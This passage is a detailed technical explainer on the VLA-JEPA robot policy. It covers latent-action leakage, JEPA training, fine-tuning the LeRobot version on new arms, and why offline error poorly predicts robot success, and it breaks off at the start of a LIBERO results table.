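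VLA-JEPA would probably be in the same range on that computer, at around eight calls a second. Its small action head might make it a little faster, but that is far from certain, because SmolVLA's rounds took almost as long as GR00T's even though the whole model is much smaller. In unoptimised software, much of that time goes into starting thousands of small operations on the graphics chip. Xu and colleagues cut each SmolVLA round from 14.5 milliseconds to 2.7 by compiling the model to bundle these operations together.

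The estimate also helps clarify the newsletter's ambiguous 10 Hz, by which topicqueue most likely meant ten calls a second. That rate on an RTX 3080 would be close to GR00T's speed on the Jetson. Ten actions a second would mean 0.7 seconds per call, about six times slower than GR00T, which seems unlikely for a desktop graphics card.

Better software could save more time than a smaller model. Xu and colleagues cut GR00T's time on the Jetson from 119 to 46 milliseconds by merging operations and storing many of the weights in 4 bits. At that speed, VLA-JEPA would have the next chunk ready well before the robot finished the current one, even though its chunks are short. However, of the 18 models, only GR00T N1.7 and $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor to $\pi_0$, had software of this kind.

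## How does predicting future video train the policy?

During training, VLA-JEPA predicts both which actions to take and how a video will continue. Sun and colleagues added video prediction so that the model could learn from videos of people as well as from robot recordings. A clip of someone sliding a cup across a table shows the movement and its result, but it contains no joint positions or motor commands, so the flow-matching loss can't be computed from it.

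### Latent actions

Earlier methods dealt with this by generating the missing labels from the video itself. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, use two networks. An inverse model $E$ receives a frame $o_t$ and the next frame $o_{t+1}$, usually with a few earlier ones, and outputs a short code for whatever changed. This code is the *latent action*. A forward model $D$ receives the code and the earlier frames, but not the next one, and has to reconstruct it. In its simplest form, with one earlier frame, the training loss is

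$$\mathcal{L} = \left\lVert D\big(o_t,\,E(o_t,o_{t+1})\big) - o_{t+1}\right\rVert^2$$

If the code is small, it should hold only what the forward model can't predict from the earlier frames. In a video of someone handling objects, that should be the action. Schmidt and Jiang keep the code small by limiting the inverse model to a fixed set of codes, which it must reuse across situations.

LAPA (2024) applied this idea to VLAs. According to *ReLAP* (2026), which reviews these methods, LAPA learns its codes by reconstructing frames and then uses them as substitute action labels for pretraining. UniVLA (2025) adds its codes to the VLA's vocabulary, as if they were words. *Motion-Focused Latent Action Enables Cross-Embodiment VLA Training from Human EgoVideos* (2026) follows the same scheme and gives the details. A frozen inverse model turns each pair of frames into four codes $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(4)}$.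 The VLA receives only the first frame $I_t$ and the instruction $\ell$, and learns to predict the codes one after another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{4}\log P\!\left(z^{(k)}\mid z^{(<k)}, I_t, \ell\right)\right]$$

Language models train on the same loss, but predict words instead of codes. Afterwards, the developers use robot demonstrations to teach the VLA to turn what it has learned into real motor commands.

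### Why the codes can miss the action

The weakness of this approach is that the VLA learns to predict the wrong thing if the codes describe something other than the action. Sun and colleagues give four reasons why this kind of pretraining often disappoints: a bias towards appearance, camera and background motion, leakage of future information, and training in too many stages.

The bias towards appearance comes from measuring error in pixels. If a hand and a cup fill a tenth of the picture and a change in the light alters all of it, reconstructing the light correctly reduces the error more than reconstructing the hand. A moving camera makes this worse because every pixel changes whenever the camera shakes.

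*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified model in which both networks are linear and connects it to principal component analysis, a standard method that compresses data by keeping the directions of greatest variation. For example, the change between two frames might consist of a hand movement with variance 1 and an independent camera shake with variance 4. If the code has room for one number, storing the hand movement leaves an average squared error of 4, while storing the shake leaves an error of 1. Training therefore favours the shake, and the resulting "action" labels describe the camera shake instead of the hand movement.

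Leakage is a different problem, and it arises because the inverse model receives the very frame that the forward model has to reconstruct. The inverse model can simply pass that frame along as the code:

$$E(o_t,o_{t+1}) = o_{t+1}, \qquad D(o_t,z) = z$$

The loss is then exactly zero for every video, and neither network has learned anything about actions. Suppose a frame is a single number, the position of a cup in centimetres:

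| Cup before | Cup after | Useful code (movement) | Copied code (next frame) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | +2 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | +2 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | +4 | 5 |

The useful code is the same for the first two rows because the hand does the same thing in both. The copied code differs between those rows, and it is the same for the first and last rows even though the movements differ. Both codes allow perfect reconstruction, so the loss is the same for both.

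Compression should limit the copying, because a small code can't hold a whole frame, but *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves that it doesn't remove the problem in the linear model. If the background varies enough, every code that minimises the loss depends on the background of the next frame, because the forward model has to reconstruct that background and can get information about what has changed there only from the code.

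They also tested LAPA on pairs of recordings in which two different-looking robots make the same movement. They gave the inverse model the current frame of robot A and the next frame of robot B, then gave the forward model the resulting code and the current frame of robot A. If the code had described only the movement, the output would have shown robot A in its next position, but it looked like robot B.

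The measurements match the pictures. Compared with robot A's next frame, the output scored 7.3 decibels lower than LAPA's normal reconstruction in PSNR, a logarithmic measure of image quality. That gap corresponds to roughly five times the squared error. Compared with robot B's next frame, the output scored only 1.9 decibels lower than a normal reconstruction of that robot.

Some latent-action models leak less. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) tested for leakage by joining the beginning of one video to the end of another. No action explains such a cut, so a model can predict the frame after it only if the code contains that frame. Their models' codes captured only a little of it. Codes taken from one video also worked when applied to another, which a copied frame wouldn't. Giving the inverse model future frames therefore risks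 leakage, but the amount depends on the model.

Sun and colleagues offer weaker evidence of their own. They used attention maps to compare which parts of an image the latent action tokens of LAPA, UniVLA and VLA-JEPA draw on most. LAPA's drew on unrelated objects across the table. UniVLA uses the written task description to keep its codes relevant to the task, but its tokens still drew on a pen that nobody touched. VLA-JEPA's concentrated on the hand or robot arm and the objects it was handling. But a few attention maps don't show what information a code contains. The robot-swapping test examines this more directly, because it changes one input and measures the effect.

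The complaint about training in stages is mostly practical. Developers first train the networks that produce the codes, then the VLA that predicts them, and finally the part that outputs motor commands. The later stages use the codes as if they were correct labels, so any mistake in the codes carries over.

Other researchers have tried to repair the codes by adding a few real action labels, measurements of motion in the image, or several camera views. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) adds random noise to the future frame's latent before the action network receives it, so that the network can't pass on a clean copy. VLA-JEPA's solution is simpler because the part of the model that learns the latent actions never receives future frames.

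### JEPA and the problem of collapse

VLA-JEPA also predicts latents instead of pixels. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) in 2022. In a JEPA, an encoder turns the input into latents, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the latents of a missing part. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from there to I-JEPA (2023), which applies it to hidden parts of photographs, and V-JEPA (2024), which applies it to video. Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed in 2025.

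A network that predicts pixels has to model details like the weave of a tablecloth, which takes many pixels to describe but is almost useless to a robot. A network that predicts latents can ignore the weave without penalty if the latents leave it out.

*Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) describes how V-JEPA trains. The program cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them. A "student" encoder processes the visible blocks, and from its output the predictor estimates the latents $\hat z$ of the hidden ones. A "teacher" encoder supplies the correct latents $h$. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences, known as the L1 norm:

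$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat z - \mathrm{sg}(h)\rVert_1\right]$$

The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, so this loss adjusts the student and the predictor but not the teacher. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's.

The teacher is there because predicting latents has a trap that predicting pixels doesn't. Pixels are fixed, but a network that produces its own targets can make them easier to predict. Suppose one encoder $f$ produces both the input and the target for a predictor $P$, and training adjusts both networks freely:

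$$\mathcal{L} = \left\lVert P(f(o_t)) - f(o_{t+1})\right\rVert^2$$

If $f$ outputs the same constant $c$ for every frame and $P$ also outputs $c$, the loss is zero, but the latents contain no information about the video. Researchers call this *collapse*. Remedies include a slow-moving teacher and penalties that force the latents to vary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose another, an extra task of recovering the robot's action from the change in latents.

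Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing V-JEPA 2's already trained encoder, so nothing in VLA-JEPA's training can change the targets. A predictor that output a constant would fail to match them. But the frozen encoder can't adapt to robot work, so the targets lack any detail that V-JEPA 2's latents omit. For a task like threading a nut, that could include the small misalignments that matter most.

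V-JEPA 2 is still a sensible choice of encoder. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) compared its latents with those of encoders trained on still images or captioned images, and found V-JEPA 2's more useful for understanding a robot's surroundings and guiding its actions. This evidence supports the choice only indirectly, because that paper adds the latents to a policy's input, while VLA-JEPA uses them only as training targets.

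### One training step

Each training example for this part of the model is a short video with an instruction, such as "push the cup to the left". LeRobot uses eight frames per video by default.

The program shrinks the frames to 256 by 256 pixels, and V-JEPA 2's encoder $F$ turns them into latents. At each time step, it produces 256 latents per camera view, one for each square of 16 by 16 pixels, and each latent is a list of 1,024 numbers. VLA-JEPA uses two views and joins their latents end to end into lists of 2,048. Sun and colleagues call the result the *world state*:

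$$s_{t_i} = \big\Vert_v\, F(I_{v,t_i})$$

Here $I_{v,t_i}$ is the frame from view $v$ at time $t_i$, and the double bar means concatenation. If a video has only one view, the program uses that view's latents twice. If it has more than two, the program picks two.

The backbone receives much less. Its input consists of the images from the first moment $t_0$, the instruction $\ell$, and the 24 latent action tokens. It fills in the tokens for each time step:

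$$z_{t_i} = p^{\text{VLM}}_\theta\!\left(\langle \text{latent}_i\rangle \,\middle|\, \{I_{v,t_0}\}_v,\ \ell\right)$$

These outputs then go to the predictor, a transformer with 12 layers and 8 attention heads that starts from random weights. It combines them with the world states and predicts the next ones:

$$\hat s_{t_1:t_{i+1}} = p^{\text{WM}}_\theta\!\left(s_{t_0:t_i},\, z_{t_0:t_i}\right)$$

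The predictor handles all the time steps in one pass, so its attention has to be restricted. Each token can attend to all tokens in its own time step and earlier ones, but not to those in later ones. The prediction for step 4 can therefore use steps 0 to 3 but not step 4 itself.

The predictor always receives the true earlier states, even if its own predictions of them were wrong, which is called *teacher forcing*. *World Models and Planning*, a page in a wiki about JEPA models, describes a related model, V-JEPA 2-AC, that adds a loss for predictions based on its own earlier output. V-JEPA 2-AC needs this training because it plans movements by predicting their outcomes. VLA-JEPA's predictor never runs on the robot, so errors that build up over several predictions do no direct harm.

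V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor receives the robot's recorded actions, so it can learn only from robot data. VLA-JEPA's predictor instead receives the latent action tokens, which are available for any video with an instruction.

### The prediction loss

The last step compares the predicted states with the true ones. Sun and colleagues print the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}} = \sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left(\hat s_{t_k} - s_{t_k}\right)$$

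This can't be the formula they used. It adds up plain differences, so a prediction far below the true value would score better than a perfect one. The formula needs a norm, which turns each difference into a distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}} = \sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \hat s_{t_k} - s_{t_k}\right\rVert$$

The paper doesn't specify which norm the loss uses, and Hugging Face's documentation mentions only "a regression loss". L1 is most likely, because V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2-AC both use it, but squared error would also fit the description. The choice would affect training somewhat, since squaring gives much more weight to the few patches where the prediction is badly wrong, and those may be the patches where something moves.

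One world state contains 256 × 2,048 = 524,288 numbers, while an action chunk contains 49. Most of the numbers in a world state describe parts of the scene that stay still, and the predictor can nearly copy them from the previous state. But even a small moving object changes thousands of numbers, so the loss gives detailed feedback on how it moved.

Training then works backwards from the error and adjusts every weight that contributed to it, except those in the frozen encoder. Because the backbone produces the latent action tokens, training changes the backbone as well as the predictor. The action tokens can use information from the latent action tokens, so what the backbone learns about the coming change is available to the action head. An early LeRobot version broke this connection.

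*LEON* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces VLA-JEPA's predictor with one based on equations of mechanical motion and keeps the rest of the design. It describes the same route from the prediction error, through the latent action tokens and the backbone, to what the action head receives. The user kamusarj checked this route while fine-tuning VLA-JEPA for a UR10e, an industrial arm. In *VLA-JEPA UR10e fine-tune*, kamusarj reports that the backbone, predictor and action head all passed a gradient check and that the target encoder stayed frozen.

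### How many tokens, and for how many steps?

Sun and colleagues divide the 24 latent action tokens equally among the time steps:

$$K = \frac{24}{T}$$

$T$ is the number of steps to predict, and $K$ is the number of tokens for each step. With $T=8$, every step gets three tokens. The VLA-JEPA paper also tested 4 and 16 steps, but 8 gave the best average on LIBERO by a small margin. The paper attributes this to 8 being close to the action chunk length of seven.

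However, these numbers don't fit an eight-frame clip, which has only seven transitions and would need 21 tokens at three per transition. The paper's count works if $T$ refers to eight future frames plus the current one, but LeRobot's default clip has eight frames in total.

Lu and colleagues' version suggests an explanation. It also uses 24 tokens, eight for each of three transitions. V-JEPA groups frames in pairs, so a clip of eight frames becomes four time steps with three transitions between them. The released model probably works this way too. If so, the paper's description of three tokens per step is inexact.

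How the encoder processes frames affects the claim that nothing leaks. The paper's formula applies the encoder to each moment separately, but Hugging Face's documentation describes encoding a whole clip. If the encoder processes all the frames together, it can mix information from later frames into the latents of earlier ones, and the predictor's input would then contain information about the states it has to predict. The backbone would still receive only the first moment, so information about the future couldn't get into the latent action tokens. But the predictor would rely less on those tokens, and the backbone would learn less from the loss.

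### What the latent action tokens can learn

In LAPA, a latent action describes what happened, and the network that produces it receives the result as input. VLA-JEPA's backbone instead has to predict the latent action from the first images and the instruction, as it will later have to do on the robot.

The predictor already has the current state, so the tokens help only if they add information to it. The most obvious candidate is the instruction, because only the backbone receives it. Two videos might begin with the same picture of a cup, which moves to -1 when the instruction is to push it left and to +1 when the instruction is to push it right. Without the tokens, the predictor gets the same input for both videos, so its best prediction under a squared-error loss is 0, which is off by 1 each time. If the tokens carry the direction, the error can fall to zero. Training therefore pushes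 the backbone to turn the instruction and the picture into a description of the coming movement, which the action head also needs.

The same reasoning applies to camera shake. Sun and colleagues argue that VLA-JEPA copes with it because latents are less sensitive to such changes than pixels, but that is probably only part of the explanation. V-JEPA 2's latents form a grid over the image, so if the camera turns and the cup moves into the next square, the latents of both squares change. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' analysis, the disturbance in a latent-action model depends on how often the background changes and how strongly the encoder reacts. A better encoder weakens this reaction but rarely eliminates it.

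It helps more that the backbone can't predict a random shake from the first images or the instruction. The shake still adds to the prediction error, but training can't teach the tokens to describe it. This doesn't help with camera movements that follow a pattern. If people in the videos usually turn the camera towards the object they are about to pick up, the tokens may learn to predict the turn along with the grasp.

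Forecasting, unlike hindsight, is also limited by ambiguous instructions. If the instruction is to move the cup but doesn't specify where, several futures are possible, and the tokens can at best describe a compromise between them. Teacher forcing reduces this problem, because after the first step the predictor receives the true state, which shows which way the cup is going. The tokens therefore probably matter most for the first prediction, since the rest of a movement is much easier to predict than its initial direction.

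The nut demonstrations had little of this kind of variety, so the predictor could learn what usually happens without relying much on the tokens. If the prediction task contributed to that result, it probably did so mostly through pretraining.

### The data and which loss applies to them

The 220,000 pretraining clips of people come from Something-Something-v2, a public dataset of simple actions with everyday objects. The 76,000 robot demonstrations come from DROID, which is also public, was recorded on Franka arms and includes the motor commands. The converted checkpoint in LeRobot lists two external cameras for DROID and no wrist camera.

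The clips of people have no action labels, but each has a written description that serves as the instruction. Sun and colleagues' published code takes a text file with one description per video, so raw internet footage would need captions before it could be used this way.

For robot data, the total loss adds the flow-matching loss of the action head to the prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}$$

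For the clips of people, only the prediction loss applies, because there is no recorded action to compare with.

| | Videos of people | Robot demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | yes | yes |
| Flow-matching loss | no | yes |
| Trains the backbone | yes | yes |
| Trains the predictor | yes | yes |
| Trains the action head | no | yes |
| Trains V-JEPA 2's encoder | no | no |

Sun and colleagues leave $\beta$ as a setting to tune and don't report the value they used. LeRobot's default is 0.1, which kamusarj also used. The two losses measure different things on different scales, so a weight of 0.1 doesn't mean that prediction has a tenth of the influence on the backbone. A large prediction loss multiplied by 0.1 could still outweigh a small flow-matching loss.

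According to the paper's training details, Sun and colleagues train on human video and robot data together for 50,000 steps, and their published code lists both datasets in the same configuration file. The paper's overview diagram makes this look like two separate stages, with pretraining on human video followed by fine-tuning on robot data. Joint training lets the researchers avoid the long pipelines they criticise, because they don't have to produce codes beforehand and the backbone learns to forecast changes while the action head learns to act on them.

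Each training step uses a batch of 256 examples, spread over eight graphics cards. If each batch contains both human and robot data, 50,000 steps make 12.8 million examples, or about 43 for each of the 296,000 recordings. The proportion of human to robot examples in a batch isn't in the paper. The learning rate, which sets how far each step can change the weights, peaks at 0.00001 for the backbone and the predictor and at 0.0001 for the action head. The lower rate protects what the backbone has already learned about images and language, while the action head is trained from scratch.

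As the table shows, the 220,000 human videos don't train the action head. The backbone can learn from them how a scene changes when someone grasps or turns an object, but in pretraining the head learned motor commands only from DROID's Franka arms.

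## What does it take to fine-tune the LeRobot version on another robot?

Anyone adapting VLA-JEPA to a new arm first has to choose one of three converted checkpoints. All three output seven numbers per action, but they come from different robots and cameras:

| Checkpoint | Robot data | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA-Pretrain | DROID, from physical Franka arms | two external |
| VLA-JEPA-LIBERO | LIBERO's simulated tasks | one external, one on the wrist |
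| VLA-JEPA-SimplerEnv | Bridge and RT-1, two collections from other physical arms | one |

VLA-JEPA-Pretrain is the natural choice for a physical arm, and Hugging Face offers it as the base for fine-tuning. The LIBERO checkpoint started from the same weights and then trained for another 30,000 steps on images from a simulator.

It is easy to train without the pretrained checkpoint by mistake. LeRobot generates a page for each model that users upload, and the sample training command on that page uses `--policy.type=vla_jepa`, which builds a new model, instead of `--policy.path=lerobot/VLA-JEPA-Pretrain`, which loads the checkpoint. The new model has none of what the checkpoint learned from DROID. Its backbone probably still starts from Alibaba's weights, but its action head starts from random ones.

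In *Output-Level Regularization Eliminates the Seed Lottery in Single-GPU VLA Fine-Tuning*, Sam and Tsetserukou (2026) trained VLA-JEPA from scratch on simulated tasks, once for 20,000 steps and once for 30,000. Both policies failed every trial.

### Replacing the layers that depend on the robot

An SO-101 has five joints and a gripper, so its actions contain six numbers, as do those of the OMX in the nut video. Only three parts of the network depend on this count, all in the action head. The action encoder takes in the noisy actions, the action decoder outputs the result, and the state encoder takes in the arm's position.

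The action encoder's first layer turns each action into 768 values, using a matrix with 768 rows and 7 columns. An arm whose actions have six numbers needs 6 columns, so the old matrix doesn't fit. The layer also adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each of the 768 values, and these biases still fit. The decoder's last layer has one matrix row and one bias for each number in the action, so its matrix and biases both have to be discarded.

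LeRobot's `reinit_modules` setting lists the parts of the network where such a mismatch is acceptable. LeRobot randomly initializes the arrays that don't fit and keeps the rest. shubham4413's *SO-101 VLA-JEPA Stack* lists four replaced arrays for an SO-101: one matrix in each of the three parts, plus the decoder's bias. Together they probably hold fewer than 20,000 of the head's roughly 155 million weights.

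According to Hugging Face's documentation, a mismatch anywhere else raises an error. This is useful because if LeRobot replaced all mismatched weights, a wrong backbone setting could swap pretrained weights for random ones, and training would continue without an error.

The check compares only the sizes of the arrays, not what the numbers mean. A UR10e's six joints and a gripper make seven numbers, the same as in DROID, so the DROID weights load without an error. But in DROID the first six numbers move and rotate the gripper, while on the UR10e they might be joint angles. Listing the layers in `reinit_modules` probably wouldn't help, because LeRobot seems to replace only arrays of the wrong size. Fine-tuning then has to retrain the head from the old meaning to the new one.

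The SO-101 has the same problem, since shubham4413's policy outputs joint positions. The backbone learned how scenes change, and that should carry over to a new arm better than the head's training on moving a Franka.

### Scaling the actions and setting the gripper

The action head works on a fixed scale, so LeRobot needs statistics from the new recordings to convert its output into physical units. The LIBERO checkpoint uses the smallest and largest values recorded for each number in the action. A single stray reading can widen that range so much that normal movements take up only a small part of it. For a shirt-folding policy, chalkp used quantiles instead, which are much less sensitive to outliers.

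These statistics are in separate files, and a policy that runs with the wrong ones makes the wrong movements. Sam and Tsetserukou found three similar mistakes in their own test code. An inverted sign for the gripper lowered success by about 15 percentage points. Using one range for all the numbers, instead of one for each, lowered gripper accuracy by about 8 points. Resizing the images at the wrong stage lowered success by another 3 points.

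The gripper has four settings. `gripper_dim` is the position of the gripper value in the action, counting from zero. It defaults to 6 but has to be 5 on an SO-101. `gripper_threshold` sets the cutoff between open and closed and defaults to 0.5.

The other two settings, `pre_snap_gripper_action` and `binarize_gripper_action`, restrict the gripper to fully open or fully closed. The first rounds the gripper value to 0 or 1 before it is converted to physical units, and the second turns the converted value into -1 or 1. Both are on by default, and Hugging Face advises turning them off for a gripper that can stop partway. If a gripper's position runs from 0 to 100, commands of -1 and 1 would both leave it near the same end of its range. Another reason to turn them off on a two-armed robot is that `gripper_dim` can specify only one gripper. Jiafei1224 kept both grippers continuous on such a robot.

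### Which weights to train

By default, fine-tuning changes both the backbone and the action head. Setting `freeze_qwen` to true trains only the head. This takes less memory and preserves what the backbone has already learned, but the backbone can't adapt to unfamiliar camera angles or objects.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise. The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

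$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. shubham4413 used $r=16$ and $\alpha=32$. At that rank, adapting a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix means training 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million. This limits the correction to a fairly simple one, which is often enough to adapt a pretrained network.

In total, shubham4413 trained 334 million of the model's 3.1 billion weights. About 155 million of these are in the action head. Most of the rest are probably in the video predictor, which shubham4413 also trained in full.

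Users can leave out the world model during fine-tuning too, by setting `enable_world_model` to false. Hugging Face's documentation calls this "sufficient for good action performance" but gives no measurements to support it.

If the backbone is frozen, leaving out the world model should make no difference to the policy, because the prediction loss can affect the action head only by changing the backbone. Hugging Face's sample command for a new robot freezes the backbone but leaves the world model on, which probably wastes memory and time. If the backbone is fully trainable or has adapters, the loss can still help, so the world model may be worth the extra memory and time.

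### One, two or more cameras

The world model uses two views, but the backbone accepts images from all cameras, so a robot can have more than two. A robot with one camera needs no special settings, since LeRobot duplicates its view. With three or more, the world model gets the first two in the configured order, so it makes sense to list the two most informative cameras first. Changing the world model's number of views requires a new input layer for the predictor.

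Each camera also needs a name that the checkpoint accepts. On shubham4413's robot, the "left" camera took the name of DROID's first external camera, and "fpv" (first-person view) took the name of the second. The checkpoint therefore receives a viewpoint it wasn't trained on in that position, and fine-tuning has to compensate. If someone swaps the two cameras when running the robot, LeRobot should not raise an error because the images still have the right size, but the policy receives each view in the wrong position.

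### Memory and training time

Hugging Face's *Compute HW Guide for LeRobot Training* estimates that training with batches of eight examples takes 2 to 6 GB of graphics memory for ACT, 8 to 14 GB for a diffusion policy and 24 to 40 GB for large VLAs. It doesn't list VLA-JEPA, but the memory used in the published fine-tunes puts the model in the last group. The run by shubham4413 used about 35.6 GB with batches of eight. Sam and Tsetserukou used 27.2 GB with a frozen backbone and only one example at a time, which is too much for a 24 GB gaming card. Leaving out the world model would reduce memory use, but none of these users measured by how much.

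Training is also slow:

| Run | Hardware | Time | Examples per second per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| shubham4413 | one H100-class card | 16.5 hours | 4 |
| Sam and Tsetserukou | one RTX 5090 | 10 hours | 2.2 |
| chalkp | 16 A100 cards | 48 to 49 hours | 1.8 |

Training on so few recordings can at least be quick. Hugging Face recommends five to ten passes through the dataset. Thirteen demonstrations of the length Cowling recorded contain about 6,700 snapshots, so the model would process 33,000 to 67,000 examples. At four examples a second, training would take between two and a half and five hours.

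For comparison, the guide gives a training time of two to four hours for a diffusion policy on a single gaming card, using 50 demonstrations of 30 seconds each. Cowling's demonstrations were a little over half as long, so training on 100 of them would take about the same time. Using fewer demonstrations therefore saves the operator time but probably doesn't shorten training, and it requires a more expensive computer.

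### What users have trained so far

The public fine-tune closest to the nut video in number of demonstrations is y4mn4t's, described in *Model Card for vla_jepa*. It uses 15 demonstrations, totaling less than four and a half minutes, of an SO-100 or SO-101 arm putting a red cube on a plate. Grigorij's page, also titled *Model Card for vla_jepa*, describes a policy for putting a toy duck in a bowl. Neither page reports an evaluation or names a starting checkpoint, so either policy could have been trained from scratch.

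| User | Robot and task | Training demonstrations | Passes over the data | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y4mn4t | SO-100 or SO-101, cube onto plate | 15 | 20 | none |
| Grigorij | SO-100 or SO-101, duck into bowl | 32 | 25 | none |
| kamusarj | UR10e, cup | 73 | not given | error on held-out recordings |
| shubham4413 | SO-101, stacking and unstacking nuts | 151 | 0.8 | training loss |

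The two smallest datasets had by far the most repetition. After 20,000 steps of eight examples each, y4mn4t's policy had gone through its data about 20 times, at least twice what Hugging Face recommends. This much repetition could be harmful. *Per-Group Error, Not Total MSE* (2026), which covers fine-tuning for a mobile robot, advises short training when data is scarce. In that study, SmolVLA showed signs of overfitting after 40,000 steps, and $\pi_{0.5}$ showed them after just 3,000 when only its action part was trained.

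shubham4413's arm stacks large, 3D-printed nuts, which don't have to go onto a thread. The 151 demonstrations cover two tasks and average over a minute each. shubham4413 didn't report trying fewer demonstrations or say whether 151 was enough, so we don't know how many the job needs.

There appears to be no published success rate for a VLA-JEPA fine-tune from LeRobot on a physical robot, with any number of demonstrations. Results for another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, give a rough idea of what to expect. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT's average success over six tasks rose from 41% with 10 demonstrations per task to 66% with 30 and 89% with 50. With 10 demonstrations, it succeeded in two-thirds of trials on the two easiest tasks and in none on the hardest. Since a policy trained on so few examples can work on some tasks, y4mn4t's cube policy might well work too.

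### Why a low error doesn't mean a working robot

Most of the published numbers measure some kind of error. shubham4413's training loss fell from 1.41 to 0.134, and the model's page includes a warning not to take this as a success rate. The loss combines the action loss with a tenth of the video prediction loss, both measured on the recordings used for training.

Offline error on held-out recordings is a better measure. The program runs the policy on images from demonstrations left out of training and compares its actions with the operator's. On eight such demonstrations, kamusarj's policy had a mean squared error of 0.00119, compared with 0.00197 for a baseline that repeats the arm's last position.

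An arm hardly moves between one snapshot and the next, so the baseline that repeats the last position is off by only 0.3 degrees on average for the joints in motion, against 0.2 degrees for the trained policy. It also gets the gripper right 98.7% of the time, because a gripper rarely changes state. But on a real robot, it would never move the arm. kamusarj's policy is better than this baseline, but the error alone can't show whether the policy ever picks up the cup.

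One reason is that only a few moments decide most tasks. Suppose the grasp takes up 5% of a demonstration. One policy has an error of 1 throughout. Another has an error of 0.5 on the way to the object and 5 during the grasp, so its average is

$$0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 5 = 0.725$$

The second policy has the better score, and it drops the object.

Offline tests also don't show how errors compound. *RACE* (2026) points out that these tests score every prediction at a recorded observation, whatever the policy predicted before. Each image comes from the operator's nearly perfect run, so mistakes can't build up.

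Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, measured how well offline error predicts success for 27 policy checkpoints in simulation. The rank correlation between error and success rate was -0.61 overall, where -1 would mean that a lower error always goes with a higher success rate. It was -1 for checkpoints that differed only in how long they had trained. For five that differed in the amount of training data, it was +0.90, so the policies with lower errors tended to succeed less often. Five checkpoints are few, but policies trained on 13 and 100 demonstrations also differ in the amount of training data. Counting only the errors at critical moments, such as the grasp, improved the overall correlation to -0.87 and changed the correlation for those five checkpoints to -0.70.

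Some evidence is positive. *The Great March 100* (2026) compared three models on physical robots and found that lower errors were clearly associated with more success. But an average can still hide large differences between tasks. In *CogWAM* (2026), one policy succeeded in 20 of 20 trials when placing objects but only 5 of 20 when sorting blocks, and its overall error did not reveal this difference.

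Jiafei1224's two-armed version of VLA-JEPA looked reasonable offline, with an error of 0.127, but had a success rate of 0% in a simulated task of putting everything in a box. That error isn't comparable with kamusarj's, since the robots and possibly the units differ. Jiafei1224 reports that the test software worked and that the policy hadn't solved the task.

### Differences between training runs

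Fine-tuning again with the same data and settings can produce a much worse policy. Sam and Tsetserukou fine-tuned VLA-JEPA 13 times on the same simulated data, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On the LIBERO tasks that involve picking out the right object, twelve of the policies succeeded in 91 to 94% of trials, and the other succeeded in 65%. Nothing unusual appeared during the run that produced the worst policy.

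They blame a collapse in which the network gives nearly the same output whatever the robot's cameras show. To prevent it, they tried a penalty that forces the predictor's outputs to vary, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), and half the learning rate. None of the 21 runs with these changes collapsed.

That is weak evidence that the changes helped. Even if they did nothing, the one failure in 34 runs had a 38% chance (13 in 34) of falling among the 13 unmodified runs. The explanation also has a gap. Sam and Tsetserukou froze the backbone, so the predictor's outputs never reach the action head, and a penalty on those outputs could affect the robot's movements only indirectly.

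Halving the learning rate takes no extra work, though, and the five runs that used the halved rate had the highest average success on these tasks, at 94.5%. If the first policy fails, training a second with another seed is also worth trying before recording more demonstrations. Telling a good run from a bad one takes repeated trials on the robot. shubham4413 recommends 20 to 30, which is enough to identify a policy that mostly fails but too few to measure a success rate precisely. For example, 15 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

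## How well did VLA-JEPA do in its published tests?

Sun and colleagues ran most of their tests on three simulated benchmarks. LIBERO tests a policy on the tasks it trained on, LIBERO-Plus alters the scenes of those tasks, and SimplerEnv tests whether training on recordings from physical robots carries over to a simulator. They also ran a much smaller test on a physical Franka arm.

### LIBERO

LIBERO contains 130 tabletop tasks for a simulated Franka Panda arm. According to *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), VLA researchers usually test on 40 of them, in four suites of ten. LIBERO-Spatial varies where objects are, LIBERO-Object varies which object the arm handles, and LIBERO-Goal varies the goal given in the instruction. LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks with several stages. Most tasks are simple. In several LIBERO-Object tasks, for example, the arm has to pick up a grocery item, such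 as a can of soup, and place it in a basket.

Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations for training and 50 fixed starting arrangements for testing. One trial per arrangement makes 500 trials per suite and 2,000 in total. The simulator counts a trial as a success if the objects reach the goal within a time limit.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned VLA-JEPA on the roughly 2,000 demonstrations for these tasks and compared it with ten other policies, including these four:

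| Success rate (%) | Average | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
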